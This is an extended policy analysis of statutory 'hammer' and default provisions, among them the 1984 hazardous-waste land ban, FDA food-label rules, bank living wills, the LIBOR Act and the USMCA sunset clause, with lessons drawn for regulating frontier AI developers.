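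A strict default does not put pressure on everyone. A company that sells waste treatment might profit from a ban, and officials who like the default can let the date pass. A hammer provision works best on an agency that is reluctant to regulate, and Congress thought it was dealing with one in 1984.

### The land ban

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write rules for hazardous waste. The Carter administration gave the work little money, and the agency missed the deadline. Citizens sued, and EPA issued the main rules under court order between February 1980 and July 1982 (Hill 1991, *An Overview of RCRA*). Under President Reagan, the agency delayed further rules, and its senior officials faced a scandal over political favouritism. Congress responded by passing the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984.

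The main provision was the "land ban", which Hill, an EPA lawyer, calls a misnomer. Firms could still put hazardous waste in the ground if they first treated it to a standard set by EPA. The ban was meant to make EPA set those standards. Congress began with the wastes that worried it most, and told EPA to divide the others into thirds by hazard and volume.

| Wastes | Deadline | Default if EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
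|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | Published a rule on 7 November |
| "California list" (for example, liquids containing cyanide or PCBs) | 8 July 1987 | Ban | Published a rule on 8 July |
| First third of the remainder | 8 August 1988 | Soft hammer | Set standards for some wastes |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | Soft hammer | Set standards for some wastes |
| Last third, and anything left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban | Issued the remaining standards in May |
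| Wastes listed after the 1984 law | Six months after listing | None | Missed the deadline |

The outright ban was the "hard" hammer. Under the "soft" hammer, a firm could keep using landfills and waste ponds for a waste that had no standard. But the site had to meet new technical requirements, such as a double liner, and the firm had to certify that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. The soft hammer ended in May 1990, when the hard hammer would apply to every waste that EPA had still not dealt with.

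EPA kept closest to its schedule when missing a deadline had the worst consequence. It published the solvent rule one day before the deadline and the California list rule on the deadline, according to a table of federal rules reproduced by J. J. Keller, a publisher of compliance guides. When the only consequence was the soft hammer, EPA left part of the work undone. Its 1989 rule, *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes*, sets treatment standards for some wastes and puts others under the soft hammer.

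Firms also had reason to believe that Congress would let the ban take effect. Another part of the 1984 law gave the owners of existing waste ponds four years to install double liners and a system for collecting leaks. According to Hill, that requirement forced more than 90 per cent of the ponds to close.

The wastes in the table's last row are the best comparison because EPA was doing the same kind of work under the same law, but without an automatic ban. The agency's own account, *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*, says that EPA missed the six-month deadline and that the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued. EPA then agreed to a schedule in a consent decree. In October 1991 it was still asking for comments on standards for wastes it had listed since 1984, according to a chronology from EPA (2020). It issued the last of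 the resulting rules in 1998.

The hammers themselves may have caused some of that delay. The 1984 law set at least 44 deadlines for EPA (Mastrodimos 2023), and a trade journal article, *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources* (1985), described an agency already overburdened. Officials with too few staff would sensibly work first on the wastes that faced a ban. Other tasks slipped too. Congress had also ordered rules on burning hazardous waste as fuel, with only a labelling requirement in the meantime, and Hill reports that EPA issued them under a court order. In 1991 EPA was still working on new standards for where waste facilities could be built. The hammers probably made EPA work faster overall, but they also moved effort away from duties that had no hammer, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

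There is less evidence that the hammers made the rules worse. The company Chemical Waste Management challenged part of the May 1990 rule, which covered wastes that count as hazardous because of a property such as flammability. The court decided that treatment must also deal with any other toxic substances in the waste, and EPA had to reconsider its standards. Haste may have been the cause, but EPA had known the deadline for five and a half years, and agencies also lose cases over rules they wrote slowly.

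### Food labels in 1992

The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 used a gentler default. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 24 months to write final rules for nutrition labels and health claims. If the agency missed that deadline, its proposed rules would become final unchanged.

The FDA published most of its proposals in November 1991. William Hubbard, a senior FDA official at the time, recalls in the agency's oral history, *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2005), that staff finished the final versions in early autumn 1992. The White House budget office did not approve them because it thought them too burdensome. The Agriculture Department, which regulates meat, also objected. The FDA wanted labels to show how much fat belonged in a daily diet, and meatpackers feared this would hurt them.

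The deadline passed on Sunday 8 November, a few days after President Bush lost the election. The administration could not reach a compromise on Monday either, so the year-old proposals became law without changes that both health officials and the food industry had recommended, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled*. The dispute eventually went to Bush, who chose the FDA's label. On 6 January 1993, 59 days after the deadline, the agency replaced the default rules with revised ones, before any manufacturer had to comply with the default.

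In the notice announcing the change, *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993), the FDA wrote that the hammer had "fully achieved its important purpose" of getting everybody to resolve the issues quickly. The agency was defending its own conduct, but independent research supports the claim. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, studied how the FDA wrote the rules and found that the hammer pushed the agency towards decisions on the main issues and strengthened it against both the food industry and opponents elsewhere in the executive branch.

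The second effect was clear in the last weeks of 1992. Without the hammer, the budget office and the Agriculture Department could have kept the old labels by withholding approval, but because of it, delay after 8 November would have left them with the FDA's own proposals. Hubbard still gives much of the credit to other things, including favourable press coverage and a fear among Bush's officials that the incoming Clinton administration would rewrite the rules. The FDA also already wanted to reform food labels before Congress acted, so the case shows how a hammer can help a willing agency but is weaker evidence about an unwilling one.

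This type of default gives the agency an unusual advantage because the agency writes the reversion point, the rule that takes effect if it misses the deadline. The FDA wrote its own, unlike the school superintendent in Romer and Rosenthal's model. An agency that expects opposition from industry or the White House has a reason to put its most ambitious ideas in the proposal, since a stalemate will turn them into law. An agency that opposes regulation could propose a weak rule instead.

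### Deadlines with no consequence

Most statutory deadlines come with no strict rule that takes effect if the agency is late. Instead, someone can sue, and a court may order the agency to follow a new schedule. Agencies have missed more than 1,400 such deadlines, according to Mastrodimos. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) write in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies sometimes never issue the required rule.

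Statistical studies disagree about how much ordinary deadlines help. Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, used ten years of proposed federal rules to estimate whether deadlines made agencies more likely to finish and how accurately agencies predicted their finishing dates. According to a summary by the R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, deadlines were associated with over-optimistic target dates and more frequent failures. By contrast, *A Race for the Regs*, which covers 1997 to 2014, found that agencies finished rules faster when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and that deadlines made them faster still.

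Both results are hard to interpret because Congress does not choose at random which rules get a deadline. If it sets deadlines mainly for difficult rules, those rules will be late more often even if the deadlines help. If it sets them when the president's party also controls Congress, agencies may hurry because they agree with the policy. Neither study isolates the effect of a hammer, so the evidence on hammers comes mostly from individual laws.

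Lipton compares two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict requirements into the Act, including a duty to check that borrowers could repay. Many would take effect automatically if the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders supplied a lot of data and won some changes, such as different limits on fees for small loans. No lawsuits followed, and mortgage industry groups later asked the Supreme Court to preserve the rules.

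The Act required only that the fees merchants pay on debit-card purchases be "reasonable and proportional" to costs, and left the figure to the Federal Reserve. The Fed proposed a cap of 12 cents but settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the purchase. Merchants sued for a lower cap and lost. A district court in North Dakota struck the rule down in a later case in 2025, and an appeal was under way when Lipton wrote. If that decision stands, merchants who wanted a lower cap may end up with no cap. A default of, say, 10 cents in the statute would have prevented that.

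Lipton works for the Roosevelt Institute, which favours stronger regulation, and two examples cannot rule out other explanations. Mortgage lenders, for instance, had just helped to cause a financial crisis and were in a poor position to fight. But the Act also gave regulators nine months to write rules on executive pay at financial firms, with no strict rule to take effect if they missed the deadline, and more than 15 years later they had not finished.

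### Hasty rules and blameless firms

Critics of hammers worry that a fixed date will produce bad rules. The FDA reviewed more than 40,000 comments on its food-label proposals and fixed problems it found, so the default was worse than the final rules. In a smaller case in 1993, the FDA proposed a rule on misleading food containers in January, and the proposal became final in May under another hammer in the same Act, according to the agency's *Important NLEA Dates*.

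Mistakes in a default rule need not last if the agency can replace it at any time. Replacing it can be expensive for firms, though, and the FDA warned that manufacturers might have to redesign their labels twice. The FDA avoided this because firms did not have to comply as soon as the default became law. Legislators can write such a delay into the statute.

A harder problem is that an agency can avoid the strict default by issuing a weak rule before the deadline. Congress guarded against this in the 1984 waste law by requiring treatment standards to "substantially diminish" the toxicity of the waste or its ability to spread. Judges could hold EPA to that test. Legislators would find it harder to write an equivalent test for AI, because experts disagree about what an adequate safety evaluation of a frontier model would show.

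The fairness objection is stronger. A factory would have borne the cost of a ban even though it cannot write EPA's treatment standards. Large firms and trade associations can speed up an agency by supplying data and dropping lawsuits, or slow it down by withholding data and suing, so it is reasonable to give them a stake in whether the agency meets its deadline. Small firms lack this influence. Even large firms may each leave the work to the others, since all of them benefit if the rule arrives on time.

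The soft hammer dealt with this better than the hard one because a firm could keep operating by using a safer site and looking for treatment. Similarly, an AI law could make a developer delay new releases if an agency had not issued testing standards by a set date, unless the developer had given outside evaluators access and published their results. The delay would start automatically, whereas the European Commission must decide to use its power to issue common rules when AI standards are late. Legislators can also tie the penalty to work that the firm controls, as US law does by requiring large banks to write credible plans for their own failure.

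## Bank resolution plans and the replacement of LIBOR

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to write plans for their own orderly failure, and regulators can restrict a bank whose plan is not good enough. This is a penalty default. A bank knows much more than its regulators about how its business fits together, and without the threat of restrictions it would have little reason to explain or simplify that business. The LIBOR Act of 2022 used a majoritarian default. It supplied a new interest rate for contracts whose old rate was about to disappear, close to what most borrowers and lenders were already choosing.

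### From a weak plan to a forced sale

Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008 without a plan for winding up its business, and governments rescued other banks in the panic that followed. A resolution plan, or "living will", should show how a bank could go through an ordinary bankruptcy without setting off another panic. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* requires each plan to describe the bank's ownership, assets and debts, and identify its major trading partners.

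The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, review the plans. A bank faces a penalty only if both agencies conclude that its plan is "not credible" or would not lead to an orderly bankruptcy. If they do, they send the bank a list of deficiencies, meaning weaknesses that could make the plan unworkable. *Resolution Plans* (2019), the current rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), gives the bank 90 days to submit a revised plan, though the agencies can shorten or extend that period.

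If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies may jointly require the bank to hold more capital, borrow less or keep more cash, or limit its growth and activities. These restrictions end when both agencies accept a new plan. If two years pass without one, they may order the bank to sell parts of its business, after consulting a council of senior regulators. The agencies can also identify a "shortcoming", a less serious weakness that carries no immediate penalty but can become a deficiency if the bank does not address it by its next plan.

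None of these penalties takes effect automatically, as the ban on landfilling untreated waste would have. The agencies must agree that the plan failed, that the revision failed, and then to impose a penalty. Suppose a bank expects each of the two agencies to have a 60 per cent chance of rejecting a weak plan, and they decide independently. The chance that both reject it is 36 per cent. If the penalty would cost the bank $200 million, its expected cost is $72 million, so the bank would not spend $100 million improving the plan. With only one agency, the expected cost would be $120 million, and the improvement would be worth making.

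The repair period weakens the incentive further. A bank can submit a poor plan, wait for the list of deficiencies and fix only what the agencies found. Public rejection embarrasses the bank and may worry its investors, but the formal penalty starts only after a second failure.

### The rejections of 2016 and the Wells Fargo sanction

The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012 and their second in 2013. In August 2014 the agencies criticised the second plans of all 11 banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014), common faults included unrealistic assumptions about how customers and investors would behave, and a failure to make, or even identify, the changes needed for an orderly bankruptcy. Thomas Hoenig, the FDIC's vice chairman, said that the thousands of pages offered "no credible or clear path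 through bankruptcy" that did not rely on unrealistic assumptions and public support, as HuffPost's *'Too Big To Fail' Lives As Regulators Slam Banks' Living Wills* reported.

The FDIC formally found the 11 plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did not join the finding. The Federal Reserve told the banks to take immediate action and show the results in their 2015 plans. Without a joint finding, the banks had nearly a year to improve and faced no penalty in the meantime.

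In April 2016 the agencies finally rejected some plans jointly. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans of eight systemically* (2016) sets out their verdicts on the eight largest US banks, and those verdicts show how much depended on the agencies agreeing.

| Bank | FDIC | Federal Reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Rejected | Rejected | Repair by 1 October or risk penalties |
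| Goldman Sachs | Rejected | Did not reject | Address weaknesses, with no penalty pending |
| Morgan Stanley | Did not reject | Rejected | Address weaknesses, with no penalty pending |
| Citigroup | Did not reject | Did not reject | Address shortcomings |

Four of the five banks repaired their plans to the agencies' satisfaction. Wells Fargo fixed its problems with governance, but not those with its complicated legal structure or with the services that different parts of the bank shared. On 13 December 2016, more than six years after Dodd-Frank became law, the agencies barred it from setting up international bank entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary.

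The agencies also gave Wells Fargo until 31 March 2017 to file another revision. If that failed too, they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their 30 September 2016 level, and could force a sale after two years (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions of five systemically important*, 2016). Wells Fargo filed in March, and the agencies lifted the restrictions on 24 April (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017).

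The sanction lasted a little over four months and seems to have worked, though it's hard to say how much the restrictions contributed. Wells Fargo was also dealing with a scandal over accounts its staff had opened without customers' permission, and may not have been planning many acquisitions. The bank was probably more worried about a possible cap on its existing business than about the restrictions, and it may already have been close to fixing its resolution plan.

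### Why there have been so few penalties

Wells Fargo appears to be the only bank that the agencies have restricted under section 165(d). In March 2017 they accepted the plans of 16 regional and credit card banks (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators Clear Living Wills for Regional, Card Banks*, 2017). The 2018 plans of Barclays, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and UBS had shortcomings but no deficiencies, according to Moore & Van Allen's *FRB and FDIC Cast a Critical Eye on Resolution Plans*. The agencies also found a shortcoming in Citigroup's 2021 plan. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022) linked that shortcoming to wider problems that supervisors had already ordered the bank to correct.

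Regulators again found a weakness in Citigroup's plan in 2023, this time involving derivatives, the contracts through which banks trade risks such as changes in interest rates. The FDIC considered it a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it only a shortcoming, so the bank did not face the formal repair process. By May 2026 the agencies had decided that Citigroup and three other banks had fixed their derivatives weaknesses. They found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the latest plans from the eight largest US banks and 56 foreign ones (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking*, 2026).

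The most recent round, in September 2026, covered 15 other large banks. The agencies questioned whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no deficiencies in any of the 15 plans (Sanneh, 2026, *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will*).

This record may mean that regulators hesitate to use the penalty. When they jointly reject a plan, they announce publicly that a very large bank could not fail safely, and they may fear alarming the bank's creditors. It may also mean that the plans improved after 2016. In a later review, GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported that officials at both agencies thought the plans had "matured", though those officials were partly judging their own success. Banks responded quickly in 2016 and 2017, which suggests that the threat had some effect, but the agencies' repeated disagreements also gave banks reason to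 take it less seriously.

Critics also complained that banks and the public could not tell how the agencies judged a plan. GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), published the day before the five rejections, found that the two agencies used separate but similar review processes. GAO urged them to publish their methods, warning that secrecy could undermine confidence in the plans. Reviews of the plans filed from 2012 to 2014 had taken nine months on average, leaving little time to act on the results before the next annual plan was due, so GAO suggested a two-year cycle. American Banker's *Regulators agree living will process is flawed, needs changes* reported that the agencies agreed with GAO's recommendations. They published an assessment framework with the April 2016 decisions, and the current rule requires them to send feedback within 12 months except in extenuating circumstances.

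An audit by the FDIC's inspector general (FDIC OIG, 2016) found that the teams reviewing the resolution plans had followed the agency's framework. But the auditors did not evaluate the FDIC's conclusions or whether the plans would work if a bank failed.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, has a different complaint about transparency. In a statement from the OCC (2026), Gould objected that the agencies had introduced costly requirements through guidance and feedback letters without first asking for public comment. They first asked banks for plans, then for evidence that they could carry them out, and later for a system to check those abilities. Gould called the process "extralegal" and abstained from the May 2026 vote. The complaint counts against the view that the agencies are too timid, because it suggests that they obtained a lot from the banks without formal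 penalties.

### What the banks changed

The public can see only part of each plan, so the agencies' demands are easier to document than each bank's response. In 2014 the agencies told banks to simplify their legal structures, to keep shared services such as computer systems running during a bankruptcy, and to produce reliable information quickly. They also wanted banks to rewrite derivatives contracts, which normally let trading partners cancel at once when a bank fails. Such cancellations may drain money from parts of the group that are still healthy. In late 2014, 18 large banks agreed to an industry protocol that delays these cancellations. Regulators in other countries were demanding the same change, so the living wills were not the only reason for it.

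Investors' behaviour also gives some evidence. Creditors lend cheaply to a bank if they expect a government to rescue it. A believable plan for bankruptcy should make them less confident of a rescue and raise the bank's costs. Economists tested this by comparing each affected bank with a weighted mix of similar firms that the rule did not cover. They estimated that the rule raised a bank's annual cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points, about a tenth of its total funding costs. The New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2018), reported that the increase was larger for banks whose failure would have done more damage to the financial system.

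This fits the idea that the plans made rescues seem less likely. But Dodd-Frank imposed several other rules on the same large banks at about the same time, so comparing these banks with smaller firms cannot fully separate the effects of the plans from those of the other rules. The plans may also have affected investors simply by showing that regulators were serious about letting big banks fail.

### The bank failures of 2023

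Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic, which failed in March and May 2023, each had a little over $200 billion of assets. Congress had raised the general threshold for section 165(d) from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018, so neither failure tested a plan under that section. A separate FDIC rule requires plans for insured banks rather than their parent companies. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Comptroller Criticizes FDIC's Bank Resolution Plans*, Gould claims that these bank-level plans did not help with the 2023 failures, which caused large losses to the deposit insurance fund.

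Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, thinks the best outcome after a bank fails is generally to sell it over a weekend, according to Orrick's *FDIC's Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025). The FDIC can instead run the business temporarily through a "bridge bank", but it found this difficult and expensive in 2023. A quick sale requires up-to-date information that buyers can inspect, and a long description of an imagined failure may be of little use. In a 2025 speech covered in American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*, Hill said that the FDIC would stop expecting banks to build their plans around a hypothetical failure.

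Credit Suisse is a closer test of section 165(d) because it had filed plans under it. When the bank was close to collapse in March 2023, the Swiss government arranged a sale to UBS instead of putting it through a formal wind-down. This suggests that governments still prefer to find a buyer when a very large bank is in trouble. It is weak evidence about the quality of the American plan, which covered only the bank's US business and did not bind the Swiss authorities. Even in the United States, a plan does not bind the bankruptcy court, and Gould expects that the failure of one of the largest banks would "almost certainly not" follow its plan. The main benefit of planning may therefore be the changes that banks make beforehand.

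In June 2026, the FDIC proposed narrowing its own planning rule so that 16 of the 48 banks that must file bank-level plans would no longer have to, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The agency also proposed charging large banks less for deposit insurance if they can show they would give it quick access to their data and systems, as Bloomberg Government's *FDIC's Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* (2026) describes. Officials can test whether a bank delivers its data on time more easily than they can judge a prediction about how investors would behave in a crisis. Gould (2026), in *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, supported putting the idea out for comment but wanted clear standards and requirements adjusted so that banks would find them worthwhile to meet.

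### A new interest rate for old contracts

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other. It determined interest payments on mortgages, company loans, bonds and derivatives around the world. After 2008, banks borrowed much less from each other, and investigators found that some had manipulated the rate. British regulators announced in 2021 that the main dollar versions would end after 30 June 2023.

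Many older contracts had no sensible provision for the end of LIBOR. A typical bond required an agent to telephone several banks for quotes and, if they did not reply, to keep using the last published rate. Suppose a company had issued a $100 million bond paying three-month LIBOR plus 2 percentage points, and LIBOR stopped at 5.5 per cent. The company would pay a fixed 7.5 per cent until the bond matured. If market rates later fell to 3 per cent, it would pay about $2.5 million a year more than the parties had intended. If they rose to 8 per cent, the investors would lose about the same amount.

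The parties could not easily fix this themselves, because the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 requires every affected investor to consent to a change in the interest on many bonds. A single investor who benefits from the old clause can therefore block the change. The main difficulty was reaching agreement, since nobody was hiding information that a harsh default rule could have forced them to disclose.

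The LIBOR Act, which Congress passed in March 2022, directed the Federal Reserve to choose replacements based on SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which measures the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because these loans are safer, so the Act added a fixed amount based on the past difference between the two. This amount was 0.26161 percentage points for three-month LIBOR. If SOFR were 3 per cent, the company in the example would pay 3 + 0.26161 + 2, or about 5.26 per cent.

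This default was acceptable partly because the market had already chosen it. A committee of banks, investors and other firms convened by the Federal Reserve had recommended SOFR in 2017, and the derivatives industry had adopted the same method of adjusting it. The Act left alone any contract that already named a workable replacement, and parties could agree in writing to opt out. For consumer loans, it phased in the adjustment over a year to spare borrowers a sudden change in payments. Some smaller banks disliked SOFR because it does not rise when banks' own borrowing becomes more expensive, and the Act let them use other suitable rates in new loans. The House had passed an earlier version of the bill by 415 votes to 9.

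Some contracts allowed a lender or an agent to choose the replacement rate, but whoever chose risked a lawsuit from the side that lost money. The Act created a safe harbour, so nobody could sue that person for choosing the Federal Reserve's rate, and neither side could treat the change as a breach of contract or a reason to withdraw. A person who chose another rate did not get this protection. If the person chose nothing by the deadline, the Federal Reserve's rate applied automatically. The safe harbours that legislators have proposed for AI developers would require more of a firm, because it would have to meet safety conditions to qualify.

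The industry committee estimated that about $223 trillion of contracts used dollar LIBOR at the end of 2020. This figure includes the full amounts on which derivatives payments are calculated, which are far more than anyone stood to lose. Many of the contracts would end before LIBOR did, and many others had a workable fallback. Supporters of the Act in Congress estimated that about $16 trillion of contracts needed it.

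The Federal Reserve missed the Act's 180-day deadline for writing its rules and finished them in December 2022. The delay did little harm because LIBOR had six months left. The replacement rates took effect at the start of July 2023 without serious disruption.

### Using these defaults for AI developers

The LIBOR Act worked where nearly everyone feared the same outcome and wanted a standard answer. Some problems in AI regulation are similar. If developers and a regulator have not agreed on a format for incident reports, for example, a law could supply one and let them replace it by agreement. But a default that most developers like will not make a developer reveal that its model failed a dangerous-capability test. That calls for something closer to the bank rules, with a penalty for a developer whose safety plan leaves out important information.

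The bank rules also suggest that penalties should escalate. The agencies were willing to limit Wells Fargo's acquisitions, but they might have hesitated much longer if their only option had been to force a sale. An AI law could begin with a limit on new releases, then limit the training of larger models if the developer still had not fixed its plan. The first limit should take effect automatically once the regulator rejects a revised plan, so that officials would have to decide to lift it rather than decide to impose it.

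A repair period is fair when a developer has made an honest mistake or the standard was unclear. But the developer should have to postpone the release until it has fixed the plan. Otherwise it could file a weak plan, release the model and correct the plan later, when the model might already have done the damage the plan should have prevented.

This would work only if the regulator could judge the plan. Bank regulators had decades of experience and could inspect the banks' records, yet their early reviews took nine months on average, and they sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same bank. Frontier developers often release new models faster than that. A regulator would need its own technical staff and published criteria, and it should rely where possible on things it can check directly. One agency should also be able to reject a plan by itself, and the developer should have the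 right to appeal.

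## Trade agreements that expire and penalties that return

A country can leave a treaty more easily than a bank can escape its regulator, and often no court can penalize it for leaving. Negotiators therefore write fallbacks into the treaty. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada ends on a fixed date unless all three renew it. The US agreement with South Korea allowed a tariff on cars to return after a breach, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed United Nations sanctions to return after one.

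### An expiry date for North American trade

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020 and kept most trade between the three countries duty-free. Under Article 34.7, in the International Trade Administration's *Final Provisions* (2023), the agreement expires after sixteen years, on 1 July 2036, unless all three governments extend it for another sixteen. The article required a "joint review" on 1 July 2026, at which each head of government would confirm in writing whether to extend. If all three confirmed that they wanted to extend, the next review would come within six years. If any did not, the agreement would stay in force, but the three governments would have to review it every year until they extended it or it expired. They can also extend it between reviews if all three leaders confirm in writing.

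A different article lets any country leave on six months' notice. Refusing to renew is much milder than withdrawing, because it leaves tariffs unchanged for ten years.

The clause was a compromise, and no earlier US free trade agreement had anything like it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the first Trump administration wanted the agreement to lapse after five years unless the president decided to continue it. An American official argued that governments update agreements only under political pressure. Canada and Mexico objected that companies would not invest under such a short guarantee, and the negotiators settled on the longer term with a review partway through.

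### The review of July 2026

Canada and Mexico confirmed on 1 July 2026 that they wanted to renew the USMCA for another sixteen years, but the United States did not. Jamieson Greer, who heads the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), said that the United States "did not agree to renew the USMCA in its current ...". *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), which the law firm White & Case wrote for its clients, stressed that every existing right and duty remained in force.

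The American demands were already public. Greer (2025), in *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*, had asked Canada for better access for US dairy products, an end to provincial bans on American alcohol, and action on an online streaming law that Greer considered discriminatory. Greer wanted Mexico to enforce its labour laws better, change some of its energy policies and stop encouraging the use of parts from outside the region. Both countries were also asked to accept penalties for companies that moved American production across the border, and stricter "rules of origin", which set how much of a product must come from North America to qualify for duty-free trade. Wiseman (2026), in *The US, Canada and Mexico begin bumpy negotiations*, reported that the American demands could in effect force Canada and Mexico to give up some car production, and that President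 Trump had threatened to leave the agreement.

Canada wanted a simple renewal, with parallel talks on separate US tariffs on particular industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Recommends Renewal of USMCA for 16 Years* (2026). Those industries included steel, aluminium, cars and lumber. Mexico also wanted renewal but accepted annual reviews calmly. Its president, Claudia Sheinbaum, said that "today is not a deadline", according to Lawder's *US declines to extend North American trade deal* (2026).

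American and Mexican negotiators had held two formal rounds before the review and planned a third for late July. Talks with Canada went much worse. On 20 July Trump ordered an additional 50 per cent tariff on certain Canadian goods. The two governments seemed close to a deal in August, but the talks collapsed on the 21st. The tariffs took effect the next day on about $20 billion of goods, and Canada announced matching tariffs. Xinhua's *Why the latest round of Canada-U.S. trade talks collapsed?* (2026) reports that each side blamed the other for making new demands at the last minute. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the American terms would have restricted Canada's trade deals with other countries and weakened its protections for the French language.

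By mid-November Sheinbaum was describing the Mexican talks as "very far along", while Carney called Canada's "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). Canada's chief negotiator told a parliamentary committee that the United States had so far refused any arrangement with full tariff-free trade. On 25 November, Greer said that the United States and Canada were still stuck on steel, aluminium and cars, but that an eventual deal would have to accommodate Canadian interests (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *U.S. trade deal must 'accommodate' Canada, says Trump's representative*).

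### Does an expiry date give leverage or scare off investment?

Robert Lighthizer, Greer's predecessor, told Congress in 2019 that with the clause the United States would never again have "permanently given away its economic leverage". Bargaining theory gives this some support. In Nash's solution, if failed talks would hurt one side more, the agreed division shifts towards the other. Expiry would hurt all three countries, but Canada and Mexico more, because they sell most of their exports to the United States.

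The difficulty is that the current agreement stays in force until 2036 even if the parties don't renew it, so Canada can turn down this year's demands and wait for a friendlier government in Washington. It has some reason to wait, since Democrats have signalled that they will make ending the trade war with Canada a priority when they take control of Congress in January 2027. The United States can also wait, because it can offer renewal at any later review.

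Tariffs also seem to have done more than the expiry date to bring about the concessions made so far. Greer credited Mexico with reforming its intellectual property rules and making customs errors easier to correct, but the talks on these changes began in July 2025, after Trump had imposed tariffs on Mexico over fentanyl and border security. In August 2026 Canada offered to drop its remaining retaliatory tariffs on American steel, aluminium and cars, and to encourage its provinces to resume selling American alcohol, in return for lower American tariffs. Lighthizer also thought tariffs had been decisive in the original negotiation, and later called those on steel and aluminium "critical to changing the dynamics", according to a Congressional Research Service report.

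A hypothetical factory in Ontario illustrates the objection about investment. It costs $1 billion to build and will run for fifteen years. It earns $120 million a year while it can sell to the United States duty-free, and $40 million a year if tariffs return.

| Duty-free access lasts for | Earnings over fifteen years | Gain or loss on the $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All fifteen years | $1.8 billion | +$800 million |
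| Ten years | $1.4 billion | +$400 million |
| Five years | $1 billion | 0 |
| Six months | $640 million | −$360 million |

A factory opened in 2026 would have ten years of access before expiry and would still be worth building. One opened in 2031 would have only five years and would just break even, so the clause should discourage more investment as 2036 approaches. The original five-year proposal would have put companies in that position from the start. The last row shows what would happen if the United States gave notice of withdrawal on the day the factory opened. Companies face that risk regardless of the sunset clause, and it was probably the greater worry in 2026, when Trump was openly threatening to withdraw.

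Nobody can yet settle the question from investment figures, because the tariffs of 2025 and 2026 would obscure the effect of a clause that expires ten years later. But the example implies that the expiry date creates both the leverage and the uncertainty. A date that didn't worry investors would put little pressure on a government, and both effects should grow as the date gets closer.

The clause also gave the three governments regular occasions to update the agreement. Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed* (2026) judged the first review a procedural success but a missed opportunity, because arguments about tariffs, migration and drugs crowded out improvements to the agreement. This is a common risk with mandatory renewal dates, because anyone whose consent is necessary can ask for something unrelated in exchange.

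The strongest argument for the clause may be that it made an agreement possible. An earlier Brookings article explains that Canada and Mexico disliked the clause but conceded it as part of the overall package. An administration that distrusted permanent trade agreements got a way out, and its partners got a term of sixteen years instead of five. Dziuda and Loeper make a similar argument that people will accept a compromise more readily if it does not bind them for ever.

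### The Korean car tariff

The US-Korea trade agreement took effect on 15 March 2012. American carmakers worried that Korea would remove its tariff but keep their cars out by other means, such as technical standards. The agreement therefore included a special procedure for cars (Annex 22-A in USTR's *Institutional Provisions and Dispute Settlement*).

Either country could complain about the other. If a joint committee of officials did not resolve the matter, it went to a panel of one American, one Korean and a chair from neither country, all chosen by lot. The panel had to decide whether the other country had broken the agreement or deprived its partner of benefits it could reasonably have expected, and whether this had "materially affected" the sale or use of the complaining country's goods. If it found both, the complaining country could immediately raise its tariff on cars to the rate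 it charged ordinary trading partners.

The main advantage was speed. The table adds up the agreement's time limits for a complaint that ends in a penalty.

| Stage | Ordinary dispute | Car dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | None |
| Joint committee | 60 days | 30 days |
| Choosing the panel | About 56 days | 7 days |
| First report | 180 days | 120 days |
| Final report | 45 days | 21 days |
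| Talks on a remedy, then notice of a penalty | 105 days | None |
| Total | About 506 days | 178 days |

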